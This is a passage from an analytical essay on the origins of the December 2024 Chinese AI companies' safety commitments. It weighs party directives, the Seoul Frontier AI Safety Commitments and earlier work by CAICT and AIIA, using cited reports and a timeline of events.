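The best statistical evidence that Chinese companies respond to such signals comes from research on corporate social responsibility rather than AI. In the 2000s the government began encouraging companies to publish social responsibility reports, covering topics such as charity, the environment and the treatment of workers. Marquis and Qian (2014), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*, studied which companies responded and whether they meant it.

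Their data covered the reports that about 1,600 companies listed in China issued between 2006 and 2009. They tested whether a company's dependence on the government predicted whether it published a report, and whether the risk of official monitoring predicted how closely the report matched what the company did. Their measures of dependence included state or private ownership, executives' seats on political councils, the company's political history and its financial resources. The results mostly supported both expectations. Dependence on the government helped to explain which companies reported, and companies that officials were more likely to watch were less likely to publish a report only for show.

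The study compares companies with one another, so it is better at showing who responds to a signal than what would have happened without one. It still suggests a test for the AI pledges. If dependence on the state drove the signing, the companies that depended most on the state should have signed first.

The December list only partly fits this explanation. China Mobile and China Telecom signed, as one would expect of state-owned companies, but China Unicom, which is also state-owned, did not. Moonshot and Baichuan needed the CAC's approval for their chatbots just as much as Zhipu and MiniMax did, but they did not sign either. AIIA may not have asked them, or they may have been slower to agree. Dependence on the state is a better explanation of why a company would agree to AIIA's request than of which companies signed.

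Later work on the same reports suggests that party signals and foreign examples can both help explain why companies adopt a practice. *State-Mediated Globalization Processes and the Adoption of Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting* (Marquis, Yin and Yang, 2017) examines how two leading Chinese companies took up social responsibility reporting, a practice from abroad. It found that political mechanisms shaped how the companies adopted it, a pattern the paper calls "state-mediated globalization". So the AI companies' safety pledge could have a foreign model and still owe its existence in China to the state.

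### "Common prosperity" in August 2021

Two of the seventeen signatories, Tencent and Alibaba, had shown three years earlier how fast a large company can respond to Xi, when the subject was "common prosperity" (共同富裕), an old party phrase for spreading wealth more evenly.

On 17 August 2021, Xi chaired a meeting of the party's Central Commission for Financial and Economic Affairs. Xinhua's *Xi Stresses Promoting Common Prosperity amid High-Quality Development, Forestalling Major Financial Risks* (2021) reported the same day that he called common prosperity "an essential requirement of socialism". BOFIT's *President Xi spotlights China's income distribution issues* (2021), a weekly review from a Bank of Finland institute, reports that he also wanted to limit excessive incomes and encouraged the rich to donate. Xi also mentioned companies, and Global Times, a party newspaper, reported that the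 government would encourage high earners and enterprises to "give back to society more".

He did not say how much, and even the goals for the country as a whole were loose. In the bilingual text of the speech published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, Xi asks for "solid steps" by the end of the five-year plan in 2025 and more evident progress by 2035. The companies did not have this text when they acted, only the official summary. The English edition of the party journal *Qiushi* did not publish the speech, *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (Xi, 2022), until the following January.

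Tencent responded in a day. At midnight on Wednesday 18 August, hours after a call with investors about its quarterly results, it announced a fund of 50 billion yuan (US$7.7 billion) for common prosperity. The fund would help raise low incomes, improve health care coverage, develop the countryside and support basic education. According to South China Morning Post's *Tencent earmarks US$7.7 billion for 'common prosperity'*, the company said the fund reflected its sense of urgency to answer Beijing's call on the rich and on big companies. The next day the state press held Tencent up as an example. Global Times' *Firms join push for common prosperity* (2021) praised its "swift response" and cited experts who thought other corporations might follow.

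Sixteen days later, on 2 September, the *Zhejiang Daily*, the newspaper of Alibaba's home province, reported that the company would put 100 billion yuan (US$15.5 billion) into common prosperity, and Alibaba confirmed the report, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Jumps on 'Common Prosperity' Bandwagon With $15.5 Billion Pledge* (2021). In its own announcement, dated 3 September, Alibaba (2021) promised ten initiatives by 2025 and a permanent working committee under its chairman and chief executive, Daniel Zhang. Of the total, 20 billion yuan would go into a fund for Zhejiang, which the central leadership had made the pilot zone for common prosperity.

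Other companies and their owners did the same. Goh (2021) names the carmaker Geely in a Reuters report. A note from the Indian research centre CCAS, *China's Wealthy Tech Companies Begin Contributing to "Common Prosperity" Initiatives*, also lists 10 billion yuan for farmers from the online retailer Pinduoduo, and gifts of shares worth more than 10 billion yuan each from the founders of Xiaomi and Meituan.

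The order of events is unusually clear. A company paid within a day of Xi speaking and said why, though no published law or order required the payment. Xi's request was vague, but this does not seem to have slowed companies down. It may have helped, since each company could decide for itself what common prosperity meant. Alibaba's version included helping small businesses sell abroad and bringing digital technology to poorer areas, both close to its ordinary business. It also called the sum an investment, while much of the press coverage described these pledges as philanthropy.

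But Tencent had already set aside 50 billion yuan for "sustainable social value" in April 2021, before the speech, so the August fund doubled an existing programme, as Bloomberg's *Tencent Doubles Social Aid to $15 Billion as Scrutiny Grows* (2021) reported. The China Project's *Does 'common prosperity' mean the end of capitalism in China?* remarks that some companies, Tencent among them, had "already seen the tea leaves". Regulators had halted the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's affiliate, and were scrutinising the whole industry. The companies were already frightened when Xi spoke about prosperity in August. His speech probably determined the timing and name of Tencent's second fund, but the pressure behind the fund had been building for months.

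In 2021 Xi's request mentioned enterprises, and the companies that answered it were already in trouble with regulators. The 2024 plenum sentence mentioned no companies, and by then the government was trying to reassure the industry. Tencent and Alibaba each responded in 2021 with their own plans and stated sums, whereas in December 2024 the companies signed a joint text that CAICT had drafted. If the AI companies had read the plenum decision as a demand on themselves, the 2021 precedent suggests that at least one of them would have reacted within weeks. The pledge took five months and came from an industry body, which suggests that officials, if anyone, acted on the signal.

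### The ministry behind the alliance

The argument is strongest on who organised the pledge, because MIIT backs both CAICT and AIIA. Singer considers this backing critical, since Chinese companies have more explicit ties to government than Western ones do.

The companies' behaviour earlier in the year also supports this explanation. Singer reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit in May 2024, but only Zhipu signed. Seven months later, sixteen others signed a text with many of the same promises. The companies' technology and their views on safety had not changed dramatically in between. The most visible difference is that a Chinese ministry's think tank was now asking. However, the Chinese text was also easier to accept because it required no red lines, meaning fixed limits on what a model may be able to do before the company must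 act. A company could have refused the Seoul text and accepted the Chinese one for that reason alone.

The party-state has several ways to make refusal uncomfortable. The most direct is the CAC's registration of chatbots, since an unfriendly or slow regulator can delay a company by months in a fast-moving market. The state has more control over China Mobile and China Telecom, which it owns and whose top managers the party chooses.

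The party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever three or more full members work, including in private companies, and large technology companies have party committees. These organisations usually do not run the business, but the party can use them to circulate documents for staff to study. Government procurement matters most to companies such as iFlytek and SenseTime, which have sold speech and image recognition to public bodies. Xi's promise of government purchasing in April 2025 gave companies slightly more reason to stay on good terms with the state.

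None of these levers was new in December 2024. They make it easy to see why a company would agree when CAICT called, but they also existed in May, so they cannot explain why CAICT called when it did. Officials seeking signatures would not have needed to threaten to use them, because companies already know about the licence.

Singer thinks the government also had a reason to be gentle, because the technology crackdown of the pandemic years had done lasting damage and officials wanted to show that they welcomed AI. He offers this as one explanation for why the Chinese commitments left out red lines. If he is right, companies were responding to signals that the government wanted both safety and growth, and a voluntary pledge without red lines suited both goals.

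### Whose initiative it was

A critic can point out that the plenum decision calls for officials to regulate, which is different from a company promising to test its own models.

The reply is that officials seldom take such sentences literally, and companies watch what officials do with them. Triolo's point about study sessions means that a message formally for the party reaches industry too. A pledge can also be a first step towards oversight. By signing, companies agreed to publish their safety measures, and CAICT gained a basis for asking them questions. This supervision is weak, but it took little effort and no legislation, and it gave MIIT some progress to report on a goal that the Central Committee had set for 2029. The objection still has some force, because the sentence would lead more obviously to TC260's standards or the CAC's tests than to a voluntary promise. Anyone who thinks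 it led to the promise has to explain why officials chose a voluntary measure.

The more serious difficulty is that a ministry can act without waiting for the Politburo. Most of the evidence supports the claim that the state organised the pledges, not that the leadership's words caused them. MIIT has interests of its own. It had run industry pledges on AI through AIIA since 2019, well before the Central Committee said anything about AI safety oversight. It also had a rival in the CAC, which already had the power to license chatbots, and a pledge gave MIIT a role in AI safety without a new law. MIIT would have had these motives even if the plenum had never mentioned AI.

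In DigiChina's collection, Wagner and Zhou raise a similar doubt about the April 2025 study session. They note that the agencies that write standards already had detailed workplans, so it was unclear whether Xi's words would speed up the work much. The same could be said of July 2024. If a leader mentions a subject that an office is already working on, the office has every reason to describe its next publication as a response.

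A citation of Xi proves less than it seems to. CAICT opened its December 2024 report on AI risk governance with Xi's 2023 call, which shows that it wanted its work to appear in line with Xi, as almost any public institution in China would. The call also came nine months before the plenum decision.

Tencent's statement of August 2021 was better evidence because it was specific. The company named the call it was answering and announced the money a day after the call, as part of a programme whose earlier size was public, so the change was visible. To make an equally good case for the AI commitments, one would want a signatory or someone at CAICT to say that the plenum decision was the reason for drafting them, or a record showing that the work began after 18 July 2024. Even such a statement would need some discounting, because crediting the party centre is considered polite in Chinese public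 life.

A weaker version of the claim survives these doubts more easily. An MIIT official who wanted to work on the dangers of AI would have found it easier to get approval once the Central Committee had named AI safety as a goal. In that case the directive lowered the risk of going ahead, and perhaps moved the launch up by some months, but did not give CAICT the idea or tell it what to write. The companies would have been answering a ministry they could not easily ignore, whether or not any of their managers had read item 51.

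## The case that the Seoul commitments supplied the model

Seven months before CAICT launched the Chinese commitments, the British and South Korean governments had obtained safety commitments from sixteen AI companies at a summit in Seoul. Scott Singer, who also stresses MIIT's role, thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. If he is right, the content of the Chinese pledge came largely from abroad, regardless of what the party's leaders had been saying at home.

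### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea. On the second summit's opening day, 21 May 2024, the two governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China.

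*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024) applies only to frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds, or levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. The company would monitor how close its models came to a threshold and decide in advance what to do if they reached one. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

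Companies could choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out that they could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. They were still expected to tell governments more than the public.

Apart from the thresholds, the companies affirmed a list of "current best practices", including red-teaming, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, labelling AI-generated images and sound, and reporting publicly what a model can and cannot do. The Chinese commitments of December 2024 have counterparts to several of these practices, but not to the thresholds or the promise to halt.

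Zhipu's signature gave the commitments a public supporter in China. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a statement to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and mentioned the commitments again at the Beijing conference in June, according to Concordia AI. In the same press release, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University called the commitments a significant step forward, and Zeng Yi, who directs the Center for Long-term AI, described risk thresholds as one of the cores of safety for frontier AI.

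The British government added four companies to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened: Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated that day, so MiniMax and 01.AI appear to be the latest Chinese additions. All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list had also signed the Chinese text, while Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek had signed only the Chinese text.

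### Singer's argument

Singer published his argument on 28 January 2025, ten days before the new names appeared. He found promises about red-teaming, transparency and internal safety structures in both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments. Both also call for more research into the risks of large models and for using AI to solve global problems. He thought these similarities, and the sometimes identical wording, gave "good reasons to believe" that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones.

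In AGORA's English copies, the two texts share only short phrases, such as references to a model's capabilities and limitations. A translator of the Chinese text who knew the Seoul commitments could also have made the two look more alike in English.

The Chinese titles are better evidence. CAICT's December 2024 report on AI risk governance calls the Seoul commitments 前沿人工智能安全承诺. The Chinese pledge has the same title without 前沿 ("frontier"). AIIA had called its earlier self-discipline pledge a "pact" (公约), so the change to "commitments" (承诺) brought its wording closer to Seoul's. But CAICT also uses 承诺 for the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House, so the title alone does not show that Seoul was the model.

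The same report shows that CAICT, which drafted the Chinese text, knew what the sixteen companies had promised in the Seoul commitments. It records their central promise, which was to set "risk thresholds" and pause development and deployment if the risk was too great. CAICT published the report in the same month it launched the Chinese companies' pledge, although the report does not mention the pledge.

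Some companies knew about them earlier, because the Seoul organisers had approached Chinese developers before the summit. Singer does not name the companies or say why all but Zhipu declined, though he doubts that lack of interest was the only reason. The approach matters for his argument because CAICT may therefore have been asking some companies in December to accept ideas they had already considered in the spring.

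Singer argues that a foreign idea would return under a Chinese name because ideas need recognisably Chinese roots to keep their legitimacy in China. For this reason, he writes, China often launches a domestic project in "Party-speak" before it joins an international effort on the same subject.

The opening of the December text fits this description. AGORA's English copy contains the phrase "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The same phrase appears in the official English version of Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), after a very similar sentence about AI's influence on the economy and human civilisation. So the drafters, or at least their translators, introduced promises that resemble Seoul's with language that Xi had already approved in a diplomatic initiative nine months older than the Third Plenum decision.

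### The precedent of 2023

Singer's example of this habit is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced two weeks before China and 27 other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to Singer, China regards the two as complementary and often praises the declaration. CAICT's December 2024 report supports this account by citing the initiative and the declaration one after the other as evidence of growing agreement that AI risks are global.

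But the initiative was aimed mostly abroad. Most of its proposals are about what "we" or "all countries" should do, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records that China's ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General five days after Xi's speech. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, which looks like a complaint about American limits on chip exports. It also calls for more influence for developing countries and supports discussions on a new international body within the United Nations. China seems to have been setting out its own position before attending a meeting that Britain had organised.

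The order of events also differed in 2023, when China published its initiative before the Bletchley declaration and so could not have copied the declaration's final text. The Seoul commitments had been public for seven months when CAICT launched its pledge. The Chinese government itself wrote the initiative and signed the declaration, whereas a ministry's think tank wrote the 2024 pledge, and it was formally up to companies whether to sign the Seoul commitments. The precedent shows that China likes to have its own version of an international text, but it is weak evidence that officials copied this one.

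China's participation in the summits did not deepen steadily after Bletchley either. The Chinese government signed a general declaration about AI risks there in 2023. On the last day of the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, a subject central to the companies' commitments. The law firm Freshfields noted that China was not among them.

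### Signing at home but not abroad

China's absence from that agreement may help explain why most Chinese companies stayed away too. The Seoul text requires a company's thresholds to be consistent with international agreements its home government has joined, and encourages the company to consult that government when setting them. A Chinese company that signed in May would have promised to set thresholds without a clear position from Beijing. This would have been especially awkward for a state-owned company such as China Mobile, whose signature on a document from two US allies could have looked like a statement of Chinese policy.

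A text from CAICT, a familiar institution, avoided the problem. It did not require companies to set thresholds, and its preamble used the party's language. A company could tell foreign customers that it had made safety promises similar to those of its American competitors, while officials at home saw a Chinese initiative. Singer's point about legitimacy is persuasive here because it explains why both companies and officials would want a Chinese text even if they had no objection to red-teaming or public reporting.

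His article also suggested that the domestic pledge could foreshadow more Chinese signatures on the Seoul commitments, with the Paris summit as the natural occasion. MiniMax and 01.AI then signed in that order, the Chinese text in December and the international one in February. But Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day in February without having made any Chinese pledge, so the approaching summit may have been the reason for all four. Fourteen of the seventeen December signatories did not follow. MiniMax and 01.AI are both start-ups, and MLex notes that a former Google and Microsoft executive, Kai-Fu Lee, founded 01.AI. Companies like these may care more about their reputation among foreign developers and investors than a state telecoms operator does.

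The July 2025 revision partly supports Singer. When CAICT announced the framework, it explained that the new text added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, which brought it closer to the concerns of the summits. It also claimed that foreign participants at the Shanghai conference had highly praised China's work on company pledges. CAICT clearly wanted foreigners to see the pledge as part of a common effort, although it developed its own document and did not ask Chinese companies to join the Seoul commitments. The two efforts were coming to cover similar subjects, but few companies had signed both.

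### The American promises of 2023

According to the British press release, the Seoul commitments built on several earlier agreements, including the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This complicates the claim that the Seoul commitments were the model.

The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "internal and external red-teaming" for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse. The companies also promised to report their systems' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Both promises reappear in Seoul's list of best practices in nearly the same words, and they are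 two of the promises that make the Chinese text look most like Seoul's.

CAICT also knew the American text. Its December 2024 report counts sixteen signatories by that November and mentions the promises to test models before release and share experience of managing risk. A drafter could have taken those ideas from the American text without consulting the Seoul commitments. The American commitments were also an example of a government gathering companies to make voluntary promises ahead of regulation, since the companies intended them to last until rules on the same issues came into force. AIIA had its own experience of this from 2019 and 2020, so CAICT did not need either foreign text for the idea.

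Red-teaming also reached China by other routes. The term is well established in cybersecurity, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. CAICT's report recommends that AI companies use both, without referring to Seoul, and elsewhere describes a Singaporean testing toolkit that includes red-teaming. In April 2024, a month before the summit, AIIA and CAICT had already begun testing large models with more than 80 attack templates. Any competent pledge on AI safety written in late 2024 would probably have included red-teaming.

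CAICT adopted none of the Seoul commitments' most distinctive features, which were the published frameworks, the thresholds and the promise to halt. Repeating any of these would have been the strongest sign of borrowing. The closest similarity is in the Chinese text's first clause, under which companies name a person responsible for safety and set out how they will identify and reduce risks. Seoul's signatories also promised to assign responsibility for safety and explain how they would reduce risks. But these are ordinary parts of corporate risk management, and CAICT's report recommends much the same structure to any organisation that supplies AI.

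The two texts also differ in scope. Singer describes both as focused on frontier models, but the Chinese commitments cover AI much more broadly, including its reliability in education and finance. They also go further on data and infrastructure security. The broader scope suited signatories such as Megvii and iFlytek, which would have had less reason to sign a pledge limited to the most advanced general-purpose models. Concordia AI makes the narrower claim that the Chinese commitments' clause on frontier research aligns with international priorities. That claim is easier to defend, and it does not depend on how the similarity arose.

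### Who chose the model

Even if CAICT worked directly from the Seoul text, someone still had to decide that Chinese companies should make similar commitments. Singer treats foreign inspiration and state backing as compatible, since he also considers MIIT's support critical. His article explains where the ideas may have come from and why companies would take them seriously, but not why officials acted.

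CAICT's reasons for wanting industry rules were mostly practical. Its December report argues that legislation is too slow for such a fast-changing technology, while industry standards and self-discipline can adapt. It adds that national regulators struggle with AI products that cross borders, and that industry bodies should work with foreign counterparts, for example on joint testing. This gave CAICT a motive to write a pledge that foreigners would recognise. The report also cites the Third Plenum decision as evidence of China's planning on AI safety, but in its account of Chinese policy, which is separate from its argument for self-discipline.

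The omission of thresholds is informative because CAICT must have known about them. Officials or companies may have objected to them, but no published source shows which did, or whether anyone proposed thresholds at all. Either way, Chinese participants took what they wanted from the foreign examples, and the result suited a ministry responsible for industrial growth.

CAICT credited the state when it announced the 2025 framework, writing that China had "actively promoted" (积极推动) voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies. As a state body, it had an interest in saying so. But its audience included foreign visitors, who might have been more impressed by companies acting on their own.

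## The case that the directives endorsed work already under way

CAICT has run independent evaluations of AI systems since 2018, six years before the Central Committee called for oversight of AI safety. Other state institutes, expert committees and universities were also working on the dangers of AI well before July 2024. Party leaders may therefore have endorsed existing work in the Third Plenum decision and Xi's remarks of April 2025, raising its standing rather than starting it. On this view, the Seoul commitments were one of several texts the drafters had at hand.

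### What existed before July 2024

AIIA published a draft of its first pledge on 31 May 2019 and invited comments for a month. A group of institutions led by CAICT had launched the alliance in 2017. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the English text of the draft. Companies would assess the risks of their systems and make sure that people could supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid "the negative effects of loss of system control". They would also carry out ethical reviews and keep studying the risks of AI. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and 360 were among the alliance's 29 vice-chairs when the draft came out, and all five signed the December 2024 commitments.

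The idea of a company pledge on AI safety was five years old when the plenum met. But the 2019 draft came seven months after the Politburo's first study session on AI, and its article on control uses the three terms of the leaders' 2018 formula, that systems should run "securely/safely, reliably, and controllably". Tracing the 2024 commitments to the 2019 draft therefore makes them independent of the plenum but links them to an earlier directive.

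A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. Singer and colleagues write that these worries first appeared significantly in policy with the 2021 ethical norms, which called for human control of AI. The binding rules that regulators issued at the time covered recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, and the regulators' immediate priority seems to have been keeping online content within the party's limits.

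CAICT's work was closer to what the companies later signed. It published a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2021 and an AI safety framework in 2022, and it presents its later advice to industry as a continuation of both. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest describe more of this work in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese institutions that resemble foreign AI safety institutes. In a November 2023 paper on governing large models, CAICT discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of human control alongside sexist stereotypes. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit and four before the plenum, CAICT and Concordia AI jointly asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier risk, including model evaluations, red-teaming and security controls.

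According to CAICT's December 2024 report, CAICT was also setting up a safety governance committee within AIIA in December 2023 and issued an AI risk management system at the same time. In April 2024 the two bodies launched their AI Safety Benchmark, a set of more than 500,000 test inputs covering prohibited content, leaks of information and social ethics. Concordia AI found that the benchmark dealt mainly with ordinary content security, though some questions concerned hazardous chemicals or tested whether a model's answers showed hostility to humanity. Companies had a commercial reason to take part in CAICT's evaluations because, as Elmgren and Guest point out, they could show customers a good score.

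The state regulation that the plenum sentence literally calls for was also already on the agenda. The CAC was assessing chatbots, and in May 2024 the State Council listed an AI law as "under preparation" in its yearly legislative plan.

One episode does not fit this account well. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on testing generative AI that mentioned, at least in draft, long-term risks such as deception by AI systems and help with biological weapons. When the committee began turning the document into a national standard that May, the first draft left those risks out. In September, two months after the plenum, the committee featured them prominently in its governance framework. The difference may have little to do with politics, because a standard has to set out what testers will check, while a framework can list distant dangers. Still, TC260 was more willing to discuss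 frontier risks after the plenum than it had been just before.

Concordia AI counted about 18 papers a month on frontier AI safety from Chinese institutions in 2024, up from seven a month in 2023. The rate was steady throughout 2024, so the increase came before the plenum. However, the count ends in mid-December, and a project that began in August would often not have produced a paper by then.

### How CnAISDA was founded

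The history of CnAISDA, the network that hosted the launch of the 2025 framework, is better documented. The fullest account of its origins is by Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. For the autumn of 2024, though, they rely partly on rumours and on how things appeared from outside.

They trace the idea to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where the British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes. Some leading Chinese experts, well connected in government and abroad, came to want a Chinese counterpart. Nothing suggested that China would create one until June 2024, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, held its annual conference. On a safety panel there, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in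 reply to Max Tegmark, a prominent AI researcher based in the United States. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month, before the plenum opened in mid-July.

The wish for an institute was therefore public only a few weeks before the party's decision, and it had been expressed as enthusiasm on a panel, not as a plan. According to the study, the decision did not necessarily imply that China would set up an institute, though some people took it as a sign that the top leadership might consider frontier AI safety a priority. In the following months, several groups appeared to be competing to become the official institute. The Shanghai and Beijing city governments set up their own safety bodies in July and September, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

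In September 2024 Zeng spoke at the United Nations and showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA had when it launched five months later. Somebody had therefore chosen the name, and perhaps the form of a network, within two months of the plenum. No official announcement came that year, despite several signs that one was close.

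CnAISDA debuted publicly at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Xue Lan introduced it and Andrew Yao gave a keynote, according to Concordia AI. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who leads a security research centre at Tsinghua, wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that it had been "established with government support". Singer and colleagues could not determine which part of the government she meant, but thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission.

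They think the government supported it mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published days before the summit, describes China as left out of the international network of safety institutes when the network began. France, India and Canada had already spread their institutes' work across existing organisations, and this form also spared the Chinese government from choosing one of the rival bidders.

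Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* gives a more sceptical explanation, describing a loose network without a secretariat. It suggests that Chinese research institutions may have had no common leadership on AI safety and that the government may not yet have decided on its approach. If so, the plenum had settled very little after seven months.

The launch of CnAISDA gathered existing institutions under a new name. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by Elmgren and Guest that IAPS published the previous October, had already described most of the network's members, according to an August 2025 note on its web page. This is what one would expect if the leadership was endorsing work that others had begun. The company pledges did not necessarily have the same history. CAICT, which belongs to the network, drafted the 2024 commitments, but no published account names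 Xue, Yao or Fu as drafters.

### Whether the experts influenced Xi

If leaders endorse the work of experts, some of the experts' ideas should turn up in the leaders' speeches. Singer and colleagues write that Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 suggest that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing the thinking of China's leadership". Their main evidence is the speech itself, especially its call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

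ChinaTalk's analyst noticed that Xi's call resembles a document that CnAISDA distributed in Paris ten weeks earlier. The document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. The resemblance is weaker in Chinese, because the Chinese version of the document, which Singer and colleagues reprint, calls for early warning (预警) about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Xi's readout mentions neither catastrophic nor existential risk, so the two texts share only the idea of early warning.

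The Paris document also uses the leaders' language. The sentence after the one on early warning calls for AI that is "safe, controllable, and reliable", which is the 2018 formula in a different order. The document was written for a foreign audience, but any Chinese official would recognise these terms. That may have made it easy for Xi's drafters to use later, or both sets of drafters may have drawn on the same stock of official phrases.

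Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI note in DigiChina's collection that the wording of Xi's list was new, but that the 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan refer to similar mechanisms. The emergency plan is therefore another possible source of the list, which drafters in the party centre could have written without consulting an AI expert.

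Xue Lan is connected to both sources. He chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms, and his most recent lecture to the Politburo, in 2019, was about emergency management. If his ideas reached Xi, they may have done so years before CnAISDA existed. Xi had also sent Andrew Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, less than two weeks before the plenum, Yao said that if people did nothing about AI "we are going to be eliminated". Xi's praise does not show that he shared this view, but it makes it unlikely that the leadership regarded such warnings as disloyal or eccentric.

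Wagner and Zhou conclude that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position on AI safety. They think it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo discussed frontier risks, because standards bodies and national security experts were increasingly doing so. Their case for continuity rests on public documents. Concordia AI had worked with CAICT on frontier safety before the plenum, so its staff knew the earlier work first-hand, which may have inclined them to give it weight. The conclusion that the speech continued existing policy seems right for April 2025, because Xi added emphasis and a more detailed list, but the list had precedents.

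### When an endorsement is also a cause

An endorsement can still affect whether and when a project goes ahead, because many people in a bureaucracy have projects they want to pursue and only some get permission. A cautious official with a draft pledge but no approval may be able to issue it once the Central Committee has mentioned the subject. The official already had the idea, but without the plenum the pledge might have appeared a year later or never.

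The founding of CnAISDA shows how a directive could endorse work already under way. Experts wanted an institute in June, the party endorsed AI safety in July, and competition to become that institute emerged publicly over the next few months. The bidders probably took the endorsement as a sign that there was something to win. But they knew that the Paris summit was coming and that other countries were setting up institutes, which might have been enough to start the competition without the endorsement.

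Political cover seems to have mattered less to companies, or at least to the start-ups. The chief executives of Moonshot, Baichuan and ModelBest had talked about AI safety in public before the plenum, yet their companies were not among the December signatories, even though the party had made the subject respectable five months earlier. Fear of raising the subject probably did not keep them from signing.

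Unpublished documents would be needed to tell whether the directives caused the commitments or only gave them cover. The most useful would be a dated draft of the commitments. A draft from the spring of 2024 would rule out the plenum as the origin of the text, but the plenum could still have helped, depending on whether the draft had stalled and who let it go ahead. The records of AIIA's safety governance committee might show this. The invitations to the seventeen companies might too, because an invitation that cited the plenum's decision would show that CAICT at least used it to persuade them.

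CAICT could evidently start a new line of safety work without a directive on that particular subject. In late 2024 it held workshops with AIIA on the safety of AI agents, such as their use in cyberattacks, and announced plans for norms on testing them, although the Third Plenum decision had not mentioned agents. The general endorsement of AI safety may have helped there too.

In its July 2025 announcement of the revised framework, as reposted by 安全内参, CAICT said it had built the text on the December commitments. It also promised to carry out the framework so that AI would develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction (有益、安全、公平), a phrase from the April readout of Xi's speech. Most of the framework therefore predates the speech, though a reader who saw only the announcement might have taken the whole project for a response to Xi.

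### CAICT's account of the drafting

CAICT has published very little about when it began to write the commitments. Read literally, a sentence in its January 2026 report dates the research, drafting and issuing of the commitments to December 2024. That is unlikely, because seventeen companies had to accept the text, and some are large enough to need approval from several departments. The date more likely refers only to the launch. The July 2025 announcement also gives only the month of publication. The December 2024 report describes CAICT's work on risk management and the benchmark but does not mention the commitments.

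The clause on frontier research mentions AI agents and robots. In the December 2024 report, CAICT wrote that the main advances of the previous two years had been in language models and models that handle images, but that many breakthroughs were now coming in agents and robots. Together with the workshops on agents, this suggests that CAICT wrote or updated the clause in the second half of 2024. But CAICT had worked on the subjects of the other clauses since at least the spring, and it could have added the two examples to an older draft shortly before the launch.

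## Do the dates fit a party signal?

CAICT has not said when it began drafting the commitments, so this section relies on the dates of public events. Seven of these events matter most.

| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | – |
| 18 July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | 58 |
| 24 December 2024 | 2024 commitments | 159 |
| 10 February 2025 | Paris summit opens | 48 |
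| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | 74 |
| 26 July 2025 | 2025 framework | 92 |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | 356 |

### What each view predicts

If party directives drove the pledges, each pledge should follow a directive, with enough time in between for officials to write a text and collect signatures. Both pledges did follow a directive, but the delays are harder to judge. After the plenum, the CAC's director took 25 days to explain the decision in an interview, and TC260 took 53 days to publish its framework. CAICT's pledge is much shorter than the framework but took three times as long. However, CAICT had to persuade seventeen companies to sign, and TC260 may have written most of its text before July.

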